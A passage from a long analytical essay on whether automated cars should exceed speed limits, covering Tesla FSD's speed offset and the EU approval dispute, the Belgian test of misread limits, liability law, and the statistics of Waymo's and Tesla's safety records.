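| Tesla, 0% offset | 45 | 60 |
| Tesla, 10% offset | 48 | 66 |
| Tesla, 20% offset | 48 | 70 |

A percentage offset is probably better than a fixed number of miles per hour, because in the Australian studies risk rose more steeply with speed on city streets than on rural roads. A 10% offset adds 6 km/h in a 60 km/h zone and 10 km/h in a 100 km/h zone, so by the studies' estimates a driver who used all of it would roughly double the risk in both places. Google's 10 mph offset (16 km/h) would triple the risk in the faster zone and multiply it by nine in the slower one. These estimates are for human drivers, and software might do better, but doubling the risk is still a lot to accept for a small saving in time.

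Tesla has been moving away from exact offsets. Drivers used to set a precise maximum offset with the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, but now they use it to switch profiles, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) V14.1 with Robotaxi-style dropoffs is here*. This makes it less clear who decides to speed. A driver who picks the Hurry profile is choosing a style of driving rather than an offset such as 5 mph, so Tesla's software chooses the number, but the driver is still responsible for the result.

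The version of FSD that a Belgian group tested in July 2026 still had an offset, along with a setting called contextual maximum speed. The name suggests a maximum that depends on the road and the traffic, but Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* mentions the setting without explaining how it works.

### Speeding by mistake

The offset applies to the limit that the software detects, which may not be the limit on the sign. If L is the true limit, the most by which the car can exceed it is

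(1 + p) × D − L = p × D + (D − L)

The first term, p × D, is nonzero when somebody has allowed the car to speed, and the second, D − L, is nonzero when the software has the wrong limit. A car with an offset of zero can still speed if D is too high, and it will hold up traffic if D is too low.

The two faults need different repairs. If a company doesn't want the speeding its offset permits, it can remove the offset in the next update. Fixing a misread limit requires better maps or sign recognition. A stricter policy won't help, because the car is already following the limit it misread. Any automated vehicle could misread a limit, including one whose developer is committed to the posted limit.

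The Belgian test shows how large the second term can be. The nonprofit Johanna.be drove a Tesla Model 3 about 400 km in and around Brussels over three days, concentrating on streets where pedestrians and cyclists are most exposed. It published the results in September. The testers used the Standard profile, set the offset to zero and switched off contextual maximum speed, so they had not asked the car to exceed the limit.

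FSD exceeded the speed limit on 16 of 29 road segments limited to 30 km/h. Its top speeds on those 16 segments averaged 44 km/h. It also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in five of 12 residential "home zones" and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. The supervising driver had to stop several of these attempts.

On roughly 90% of the segments, the car's screen showed a limit that was too high. Sometimes it briefly showed 30 km/h after the car passed the sign, then went back to 50. The cameras may have read the sign correctly before a limit stored in a map replaced that reading.

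Misread speed limits probably account for most of the speeding in the 30 km/h zones. If 90% means 26 of the 29 segments, the screen showed the wrong limit on at least 13 of the 16 where the car was speeding. The car's average peak speed of 44 km/h was also below the 50 km/h that the screen often showed, so the car was typically within the limit its software was using. On at least ten other segments, the car stayed within the real limit even though the screen showed the wrong one, perhaps because of traffic or the shape of the street.

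If a pedestrian is about 9 metres ahead on a dry road, a car travelling at 30 km/h with a reaction time of half a second can just stop in time. At 44 km/h, the same car would hit the pedestrian at 37 km/h (23 mph). In the European figures from the third section, the risk of death rises steeply from about that speed.

Showing the wrong speed limit on the screen also weakens human supervision. If the car does 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, an attentive driver can see the problem and brake when the screen shows 30, but when it shows 50, the driver has to have noticed the sign. The same fault would make the warnings from intelligent speed assistance in new European cars unreliable.

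Johanna.be tested one car with one version of the software, on roads chosen for their risk. Even if the 29 segments had been a random sample, the true share of segments with speeding could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The counts also don't show whether human drivers do better on the same streets. According to Carscoops, the group found that FSD was generally courteous to pedestrians and cyclists and yielded to them. The test is therefore good evidence that FSD can't be relied on to identify the speed limit in Brussels, but it doesn't show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver.

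### Tesla's robotaxis and school zones

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which use an automated driving system. Sherwood News found several videos from their early days in Austin of them going 5 mph or more over the limit. Supporters of the company defended the speeding, saying it was safer to match traffic. Tesla did not answer questions about its policy. Fans and critics choose which clips to post, so the videos show that the cars sometimes speed but not how often.

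Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who co-wrote the paper on net risk metrics, objected in Sherwood News to comparing speeding robotaxis with speeding people, because a computer, unlike a person, does not risk a fine or jail for breaking the law.

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and it began evaluating the petition on October 9 (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year, whether or not anyone has seen them speeding.

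The evidence so far consists only of three social media videos that the petitioner supplied and one other report in NHTSA's file, which may be the petition itself. None of the reports involves a crash or an injury, but that isn't very reassuring, because a fleet of 1,000 cars spends little of its time in active school zones and could speed in them for a long time before hitting anyone. In mid-October the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

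If the claim is true, the videos alone may not show which fault is responsible. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so software can read the sign correctly and still apply the wrong limit. Or it may recognise the lower limit and exceed it to keep up with traffic. Investigators would need the car's record of the limit it was using. If the record shows the ordinary limit, Tesla has to improve how the car detects active school zones, and if it shows the lower one, Tesla has to change how the software chooses its speed.

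## What does the law ask when the limit and the traffic disagree?

In most places, a driver has to obey the posted limit and the basic speed rule at the same time. The highest legal speed is therefore the lower of the two:

v_legal = min(L, B)

where L is the posted limit and B is the highest speed that is reasonable for the conditions. On the example road on a clear day, B may well be above 45 mph, so the limit decides. In the fog of the first section, the legal maximum for a machine with a half-second reaction time is about 39 mph, whatever the sign shows.

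German law makes B easier to program than American law does. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see, so a planner can put that distance into the stopping formula and solve for the speed. The American "reasonable and prudent" standard doesn't specify a distance to use in the formula.

Some American states make L less rigid. The Texas Transportation Code treats a speed above the limit as prima facie evidence that the speed was unreasonable, so the driver can try to prove otherwise. California does the same on many city streets, but not for its absolute maximums, such as 65 mph on most freeways. If the example road were in Texas, a driver could argue that 48 mph was reasonable there. A company with sensor recordings of the road, the weather and every nearby car could argue this better than most people. But it would have to argue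 about a particular place and moment, and a general belief that matching traffic is safe would not be enough.

### Keeping up with traffic

Keeping up with traffic is no defence to breaking an absolute limit, and the police can stop any driver who exceeds it. Where the limit is only prima facie, the surrounding traffic is relevant, because California's basic speed rule includes traffic among the conditions a driver must consider. A court can still decide that everybody was going too fast.

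California forbids driving so slowly that it blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, but it exempts a driver whose lower speed is necessary for safety or complies with the law. On the freeway from the third section, where the limit is 60 mph and traffic averages 70, a car can therefore obey the limit by driving at 60 without illegally obstructing traffic. It must use the right-hand lane, because California requires any vehicle moving slower than the normal speed of traffic to keep right.

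### Emergencies

The law excuses some speeding in emergencies. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, justifies an otherwise illegal act if the person believes it is necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the law was meant to prevent. People can lose this defence if their own carelessness created the emergency. English courts accept a narrower excuse, duress of circumstances, which requires a threat of death or serious injury. In *R v Conway*, the Court of Appeal quashed a man's conviction for reckless driving because the jury had not considered whether he was fleeing from men he thought were about to attack his passenger.

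If a truck drifts towards an automated car doing 60 mph in a 60 zone, and another vehicle is so close behind that braking would cause a crash, speeding up to 68 mph for three seconds is a good case for necessity. Driving at 68 mph whenever other cars do is not, because there is no immediate threat and the car can use the right-hand lane. Waymo's freeway exception for "extraordinary circumstances" resembles the emergency, while an ordinary speed offset resembles keeping up with traffic.

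Emergencies are different for software because an engineer decided months earlier what the car would do. A human driver has a second to react, while the engineer had time to make the car leave a truck's blind spot before anything went wrong. A court would have to choose whether to judge the car's reaction in the emergency or the engineer's earlier decision.

Having a sick passenger is a weaker excuse for speeding than it may seem, because driving five miles at 55 mph instead of 45 saves only 73 seconds, and a robotaxi company can call an ambulance.

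### Civil claims after a crash

A traffic fine is small compared with what a company may owe an injured person. In most of the United States, breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence, a rule called negligence per se. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, the rule applies if the safety law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and protect the kind of person who was hurt, and the violator has no accepted excuse.

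The victim must also show that the speeding caused the harm. In the third section's pedestrian example, a car going 3 mph over the limit hits someone at 20 mph, when at the limit it would have stopped in time. This would be hard to prove with a human driver, but an automated car may have recorded its own speed and the pedestrian's position many times a second.

One accepted excuse for breaking the law is that obeying it would have been more dangerous. The classic case is *Tedla v. Ellman*, which New York's highest court decided in 1939. State law required pedestrians to walk facing oncoming traffic. A brother and sister walked on the other side of the highway because far more cars were passing on the required side, and a car hit them from behind. The court refused to treat them as automatically negligent.

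A developer could use the same argument to justify matching faster traffic, but would need evidence that the extra speed reduced the danger on that road. The Australian studies suggest that extra speed increases the danger on the example road. The argument is stronger on a freeway where traffic is 10 mph over the limit, but even there the calculation in the third section favours the slower car unless same-direction crashes are common.

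Under California's Evidence Code, someone who broke a safety law is presumed negligent. The usual way to rebut this is to show that they acted as a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law" would have done. A company that designed its cars to exceed the speed limit can hardly show that.

A company can lose a negligence suit even if its car obeyed the speed limit. Under the *Restatement*, a person who complies with a statute can still be negligent, for example by driving at a legal 45 mph in fog.

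A manufacturer can be held liable even when a human driver is responsible for the car. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla one third of the blame, and the driver two thirds, for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. The driver had been doing about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone with a foot on the accelerator. The case was not about a speed offset, but Tesla's position would presumably have been worse if software had chosen that speed.

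### When nobody is driving

In 2017, Texas allowed driverless cars if they could comply with its traffic laws, and held the owner of the automated driving system responsible as the operator. California's 2018 rules required manufacturers to certify that their driverless vehicles were designed to obey the state's Vehicle Code except when breaking it was necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. For example, a car could cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. A developer might try to extend this exception to speeding to keep up with traffic, but would have to show that the speeding was necessary for safety.

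Enforcing the duty was harder. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has to pass it on to the California DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit, which would cost the company far more than any speeding ticket. One notice for driving 48 mph in a 45 mph zone would probably not lead to that, but a hundred identical notices would be evidence that the company had chosen to let its cars exceed the limit.

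Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally, and defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This allows for a car that occasionally misses a sign, but a car programmed to exceed the limit by a set margin whenever traffic is fast enough would be hard to describe as having a low risk of an infraction.

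The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall with these vehicles than without them. This standard resembles the test for careless driving, which is driving that falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. The Act's standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or speeding. The government gathered evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

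In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commissions, which review the law for the British government, asked whether automated vehicles might be allowed to exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police already allow. Police guidance in England and Wales generally sets the threshold for action at 10% over the limit plus 2 mph, so a driver in a 30 mph zone can usually expect no penalty below 35 mph. The 2024 Act contains no permission for automated vehicles to use this tolerance.

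### Europe's dispute over the speed offset

The longest argument about whether software may speed on purpose concerns a driver assistance system, Tesla's FSD (Supervised). American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators check them afterwards, but in the EU an authority must approve them first. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries could adopt it individually or vote to extend it to the whole EU.

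FSD needed exemptions from the existing rules. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation by two RDW officials, explains that FSD is an end-to-end system, in which one large machine-learning model turns sensor data directly into control signals. The officials argue that regulators sometimes cannot practically hold such a model to specific limits. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer proves that the technology is at least as safe as the rules it departs from require.

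The European version has none of the American profiles, such as Hurry and Mad Max. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport regulator, describes two other ways it could exceed a limit. One was the contextual speed setting, which adapts the car's speed to other traffic if the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. The other was the speed offset, which drivers could set as high as 50%, allowing 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

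#### The case for the offset

Tesla gave regulators two reasons for the offset, according to Traficom. The software sometimes misreads the limit, so without an offset the car might go too slowly for the situation. A car that kept strictly to the limit could also disrupt traffic when other drivers were speeding.

Carmakers had made similar arguments before. At a UN meeting in September 2023, their international association, OICA, wanted drivers to decide the speed because of misread limits, ambiguous situations, traffic flow and speedometer error (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). European Commission researchers presented work at the same session on the correlation between crashes and variance in speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *Assessment of speed variance*, 2023). As the third section explained, we can't tell from such a correlation whether the slower cars are the dangerous ones.

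The first of Tesla's reasons explains why the margin was so large. If the software reads a 50 km/h limit as 30, a 10% offset gets the car only to 33 km/h, but a 50% offset gets it to 45. The same setting makes the opposite mistake worse. If the software reads a 30 km/h limit as 50, as it often did in the Belgian test, a car with a 50% offset may do 75. When the software reads a limit as too low, the driver can also press the accelerator, which corrects the speed there without letting the car speed everywhere else.

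Speedometer error is an even weaker reason. UN rules let a speedometer show more than the true speed but never less, so a human driver who holds the needle at 50 km/h is often going slower than that. Software that knows the car's true speed can drive at exactly 50 without any offset.

The argument about traffic is better, but it doesn't require 50%, because 10% is enough to keep up with the average car on the example road.

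Some countries accepted the offset because a human remains in charge. Denmark's road authority said that drivers are fully responsible for obeying limits while using FSD, and an Estonian official gave a similar reason for approving FSD despite concerns about speeding, according to Claims Journal (2026). Ordinary cruise control will also hold an illegal speed if the driver selects one, but with FSD the driver chooses a percentage and the software decides when to use it.

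RDW defended the system as a whole in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million km of European driving. RDW checked Tesla's data independently and required monthly safety reports instead of annual ones. It concluded that strictly monitoring the driver makes FSD at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

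The testing was extensive, but it provides little evidence about the offset because RDW gives no separate results for cars that were using it. The 24 million km covered is also a short distance for judging fatal crashes. At roughly five deaths per billion km, the rate in the safer European countries, ordinary traffic would have about 0.1 deaths over that distance.

The Dutch infrastructure minister, Karremans, refused an MP's request to pause the approval. Dutch News' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* reports that the minister did not want to make the process political or cast doubt on a system that RDW had tested independently.

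#### The case against it

The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's roads, objected to letting automated systems routinely exceed speed limits. In a letter of 30 April that became public in June, it wrote that this "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. It recommended that EU countries vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the feature that allows it, Claims Journal reports.

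Traficom was friendlier, calling its overall view positive and saying that FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver. But it pointed out that the offset enables intentional speeding, which might become very common among FSD users because it is already very common in Finland. It also asked whether the approval had sufficiently considered cars going unusually fast for their surroundings, since a deep-learning system may perform poorly in situations its training did not cover.

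The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit in Brussels, had questioned the evidence from the start. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) cites American research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than automatic emergency braking and similar systems. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions. ETSC also said that Tesla had never requested an exemption for the offset, according to Týden.cz's *Spor o Tesla FSD v Evropě sílí* (2026), a Czech report. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that delaying approval would cost lives.

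The relevant UN rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance systems. According to its introduction, manufacturers must design a system to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres that the system starts, but not in those that the driver starts. The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane, so driving too fast in a straight line isn't one. The introduction alone therefore doesn't prove ETSC right or wrong. That depends on the regulation's detailed requirements for speed.

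ETSC's point about the exemption matters whether or not the offset was legal. Article 39 requires a manufacturer to prove equivalent safety only for the rules from which it seeks an exemption. If Tesla sought none for the offset, it did not have to prove under that article that the offset was safe.

Researchers have also criticised Tesla's evidence for FSD in general. Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine the studies Tesla had sent to regulators (*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla had driven too few kilometres with FSD in Europe to compare crash rates, so it used substitutes such as hard braking and honking. The researchers found no evidence in these measures that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Reuters also found that Tesla had repeatedly pressed RDW for a less intensive review. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers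 is routine and does not compromise its independence.

#### The cut to 10% and the vote

On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum offset to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same article adds that Germany had promised to vote for FSD if Tesla renamed it and limited the offset to 10%. Tesla did both, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. On 16 November, RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

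The cut from 50% over the limit to 10% over matters a lot for safety, because it lowers a car's kinetic energy from 2.25 times what it would be at the limit to 1.21 times. But it doesn't stop cars from misreading signs, so a car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 50 may still drive at 55.

EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so without them almost every other country would have to agree. This gave Germany's condition great weight. France had also worried about speeding, but Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France would vote in favour.

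The committee had not voted by 5 December. Its next meeting is on 15 December, after a postponement (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). According to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026), the draft agenda lists a possible vote for the first time. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission still requires further safety changes before approval.

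According to the Danish road authority, if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too. RDW had earlier said that the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands if there was no majority in favour. The two accounts may describe different results, since a vote can end without the required majority on either side.

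A vote in favour would require the Commission to adapt the general rules, and Traficom expects the technology to be open to all manufacturers, not just Tesla, after about two years. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a committee that meets behind closed doors would in effect be deciding general policy on assisted driving.

### When a police tolerance becomes a setting

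A 10% margin looks modest because many police forces ignore speeding by about that much. The table applies the threshold used in England and Wales to Tesla's old and new maximums, in mph, although Britain has no vote in the EU.

| Posted limit | Police threshold | Maximum with 10% offset | Maximum with 50% offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 33 | 45 |
| 50 | 57 | 55 | 75 |
| 70 | 79 | 77 | 105 |

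A car with the new maximum would always stay 2 mph below the threshold. As long as it read the signs correctly, it could speed all day and normally not get a ticket.

Other countries tolerate less. At city speeds, German police subtract 3 km/h from a measured speed to allow for error, and French speed cameras subtract 5. A car doing 55 km/h in a 50 zone would therefore count as speeding in Germany, where the driver would get the fine, but not in France, even with the same software and setting.

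Police tolerate some speeding for reasons that mostly don't apply to software. Radar guns and speedometers are inexact, people's attention wanders, and officers have more serious offenders to stop. A computer can hold a speed to within a fraction of a mile per hour without lapses in attention, so if it exceeds the limit by 10%, someone has allowed it to.

An officer can also vary the tolerance, ignoring 49 mph on an empty road but stopping a driver for it outside a school. A fixed percentage margin is the same in both places. A developer could program the margin to shrink near schools, but would then be exercising the discretion that used to belong to the police.

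Even a small margin can have a large effect across a whole fleet. Suppose automated cars replace all the traffic on the example road, and that fatal risk rises with each car's speed as in the calculation by Campolettano and colleagues. If every car does exactly 45 mph, the model predicts about 50% fewer deaths than with human drivers. If every car does 49.5 mph, a 10% offset, it predicts only 10% fewer, so the offset removes four fifths of the benefit. The fleet would still be safer than human drivers, mainly because nobody would be driving at 60.

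Road agencies might respond by setting lower limits. An agency that wants traffic to move at 50 km/h and knows that most cars will exceed the limit by 10% could post 45. Cars using the offset would then go no faster than if they had obeyed a limit of 50, and people who still obeyed the sign would drive more slowly than the agency intended.

One advantage of a written tolerance over an informal one is that a regulator can find and change it. Nobody knows exactly how much speeding each police officer in Europe ignores, and changing officers' habits would take years. Tesla's margin was a known number, and once enough governments objected, the company could reduce it in every eligible car with a software update.

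## Can safety be measured well enough to serve as the target?

A developer that aims at measured safety has to know whether its cars do more harm at 48 mph than at 45. Deaths matter most, but they are so rare per mile that even with a very large fleet, the developer would learn little about how speed affects harm by counting them.

### Miles without a death

Human drivers on surface streets in the Phoenix area have about 0.0168 deaths per million miles, according to Campolettano and colleagues, or one death every 60 million miles. Suppose an automated fleet drives m million miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per million miles, and deaths happen independently at a constant rate, the probability of having none is

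P(no deaths) = exp(−r·m)

To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, this probability has to be 5% or less. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so r·m has to be at least 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after m million miles without a death, the highest rate that is still plausible is 3/m. For the Phoenix rate,

m = 3 / 0.0168 ≈ 179

The fleet therefore needs to drive about 180 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the human rate. If one person dies, it needs about 280 million miles, and if two die, about 375 million.

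This calculation is a little too simple. One crash can kill several people, so deaths aren't fully independent. Also, when two human drivers collide and someone dies, the human rate spreads that death over the miles of both cars, while an automated fleet's record would include the whole death even if only one of the cars belonged to the fleet. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes is fairer. If there were 1.5 such vehicles for each death, the fleet would need only 120 million miles.

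### Comparing two speeds

A company that knows its cars are safer than human drivers still doesn't know which speed to choose. Suppose it runs half its cars at 48 mph and half at 45, for equal distances on roads like the example road, and the slower cars have 32% fewer deaths. Elvik's model predicts that reduction when all traffic slows by that much. The effect might differ when only some of the cars on the road slow down, but the Australian case-control studies suggest it would be at least as large.

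Let n₁ be the number of deaths in the faster group and n₂ the number in the slower group. The logarithm of the ratio between their death rates has a variance of about

1/n₁ + 1/n₂

Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, in a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For that, the logarithm has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors away from zero. The steps are

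- ln 0.68 = −0.386, so the standard error can be at most 0.386 / 2.80 = 0.138
- the variance can be at most 0.138² = 0.0190
- n₂ = 0.68·n₁, so the variance is (1 + 1/0.68) / n₁ = 2.47 / n₁
- n₁ = 2.47 / 0.0190 = 130.

The company would need about 130 deaths in the faster group and 88 in the slower one. If the faster cars have the Phoenix death rate of 0.0168 per million miles, each group would have to drive nearly 8 billion miles.

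No company could run this experiment, because it would have to keep its software unchanged for billions of miles and let about 42 more people die in the faster group than in the slower one. The required distance also grows as the cars get safer. With a death rate one fifth of the human rate, each group would need nearly 39 billion miles. Choosing between 47 and 48 mph is harder still, because the model predicts a difference of only 12%. Even at the human death rate, detecting that difference would take about 60 billion miles at each speed.

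### What can stand in for deaths

Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring them gives an answer sooner. The table repeats the calculation for serious and slight injuries, using Elvik's coefficients for each. The injury rates come from the crash record of Waymo and its human benchmark, described below.

| Outcome | Predicted fall, 48 to 45 mph | Number needed at 48 mph | Miles per speed, human rate | Miles per speed, Waymo's rate |
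|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 32% | 130 | 7.7 billion | unknown |
| Serious injury crashes or worse | 25% | 220 | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| All injury crashes | 18% | 470 | 120 million | 700 million |

A large robotaxi company could run a test based on all injury crashes. The test could even be legal if the company randomly assigned cars to drive at the speed limit or 3 mph below it.

But injury crashes predict deaths only if the number of deaths per injury crash stays the same, and speed changes that number. In Elvik's model, raising speed from 45 to 48 mph increases slight injuries by 21% and deaths by 47%. A company that used injury crashes as its target would underestimate the harm of going faster. It could also miss the harm from a change that prevented many minor rear-end crashes but killed a few more pedestrians.

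A machine records airbag deployments, so the count doesn't depend on who calls the police or reports a minor injury. The count tracks deaths among people in cars reasonably well if the cars being compared have similar airbags and deployment thresholds. It is a poor guide to pedestrian deaths because a car can kill a pedestrian without slowing abruptly enough to set off an airbag.

Insurance claims include many crashes that the police never hear about. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Claims can predict deaths only if people are as likely to claim against a robotaxi company as against a neighbour, and if small claims rise and fall with fatal crashes. Claims also depend on who is at fault, so if a speeding driver runs into the back of a slow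 robotaxi, there may be no claim against the robotaxi company.

Near misses, such as emergency braking, are more common still. They predict deaths only if the same proportion of them become crashes, and the same proportion of those crashes are fatal, whether a person or software is driving. Figures from Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for European regulators, suggest that this condition doesn't hold. Cars using FSD had 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking than Teslas that people drove themselves, but only 40% to 69% fewer major collisions. Near misses therefore overstated the improvement in crashes, and these data don't show what happened to deaths. Software that rarely brakes hard may be anticipating danger well, or it may be failing to detect some of it.

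Simulation is the only substitute that can easily isolate the effect of speed, because a developer can rerun the same encounter at 45 and 48 mph with everything else unchanged. The developer can then use injury research to convert the simulated impact speed into a probability of serious harm, so each simulated crash adds some information about severe harm. Campolettano and colleagues, for instance, cite a 22% risk of serious injury for a pedestrian hit at 30 mph and 45% at 40 mph.

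The result is accurate only if the simulated people step into the road as often as real people do and react as real people would. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but a set of human crashes can't include the mistakes that only software makes, so this test would not have revealed that Waymo's cars would drive into closed construction areas on freeways.

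### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash record is the best of any automated fleet. The latest version, which Waymo announced on September 24, 2026, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Rates are per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury crashes or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
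| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| All injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, with cyclists by 86% and with motorcyclists by 82%.

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for all injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

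The 95% reduction in serious crashes implies that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count could also rise by a few, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the Phoenix rate, human drivers would have between four and five deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were involved in even one death, the difference would not be statistically significant at 95% confidence.

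The record has other gaps. It doesn't adjust for time of day, and these cities get little snow. It counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out crashes that a slow Waymo car causes among the vehicles behind it. The human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. So the record can't show whether the cars meet Britain's standard of a "careful and competent" driver.

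Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. These results would have to be very wrong for Waymo's cars to be as dangerous on city streets as the average driver.

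### How much of that comes from obeying the limit?

Waymo's crash record can't show how much following the speed limit affects safety, because all of its cars follow the limit and none has a human driver who might be drunk, tired or looking at a phone. To separate the effect of speed from the effect of removing the human driver, Waymo would need data on cars that speed but are otherwise the same, or on human drivers who never speed but are otherwise typical.

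The compliance model by Campolettano and colleagues predicts that full compliance with speed limits would cut serious injuries by 18% to 30%, depending on the road. If that also applies to serious crashes in Waymo's five cities, compliance would lower the human rate from 0.21 to about 0.15–0.17 per million miles. Other factors would have to cut the remaining rate by more than 90% to match Waymo's. On this rough estimate, obeying the limit is a useful part of the benefit but not the main part. A Waymo car driving at 48 mph on the example road would therefore probably still be much safer than the average human driver there, though probably more dangerous than the same car at 45.

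The record is more useful for checking the fear that slow cars get hit from behind. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 for the human benchmark. That 48% reduction is much smaller than the 96% for intersection crashes, and rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some may well happen because the cars are slower or brake sooner than people expect. But if obeying the limit were a serious hazard on city streets, rear-end crashes should be more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, and they are about half as common. This result may not carry over to freeways, where speed differences are larger.

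### Tesla's safety statistics

*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a Tesla policy manager emailed slides to Swedish regulators in spring 2026, soon after RDW approved FSD. In the slides, Tesla claimed that its cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. Tesla had also sent RDW a link to its safety report in 2024. Independent researchers told Reuters that the statistics were misleading. The 32,000 figure, for example, assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

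The largest error the researchers found was in the definition of a crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but its national figure included every crash after which a vehicle was towed, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. For an earlier Reuters investigation (2026), Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, compared Tesla's airbag crashes with airbag crashes nationally. Tesla claimed at the time that its cars went 10 times as far between crashes with FSD or the older Autopilot, but Benedetti found that they went about three times as far. If the same correction applies to Tesla's newer claim of seven times as far for FSD alone, that figure falls to about two.

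Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on or had been off for less than five seconds. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver assistance system switches off. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash, although the software may have created the situation.

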